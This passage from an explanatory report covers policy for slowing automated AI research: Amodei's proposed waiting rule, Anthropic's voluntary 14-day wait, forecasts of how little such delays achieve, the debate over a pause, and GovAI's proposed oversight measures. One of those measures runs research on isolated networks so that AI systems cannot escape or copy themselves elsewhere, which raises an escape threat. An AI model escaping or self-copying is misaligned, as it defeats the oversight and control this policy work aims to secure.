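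Even this forecast assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Regulators would also need to know which model had done which work. That would be difficult at a company like Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

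Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and imagines self-improvement running through six more generations of Claude. Six such waits would total 84 days. Lifland estimates that the voluntary wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the CEO's essay also disclosed a delay in training. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more.

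Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for AI's benefits. Others doubt that even American companies would cooperate. Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, said in June 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

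GovAI proposes a wider range of measures for governments to consider:

- Companies would have to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and how they oversee the systems doing the work.
- Independent evaluators would test such systems before companies used them internally.
- Companies would have to meet safety requirements before continuing, and might face a limit on how much capabilities could rise in a given period.
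- Data centres would have ways to pause particular AI research jobs.
- Some automated research would take place on isolated networks, so that AI systems could not escape or copy themselves elsewhere.

Reporting and independent testing would be useful even if progress were slow, because outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to publish. Limits on capabilities are harder to justify and enforce. Researchers would have to agree on a measure of capability, and other countries would want proof that everyone was obeying the limit. GovAI therefore also recommends developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them.

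Such powers could also do harm. GovAI warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. And slowing AI progress could delay medical treatments by years or decades.
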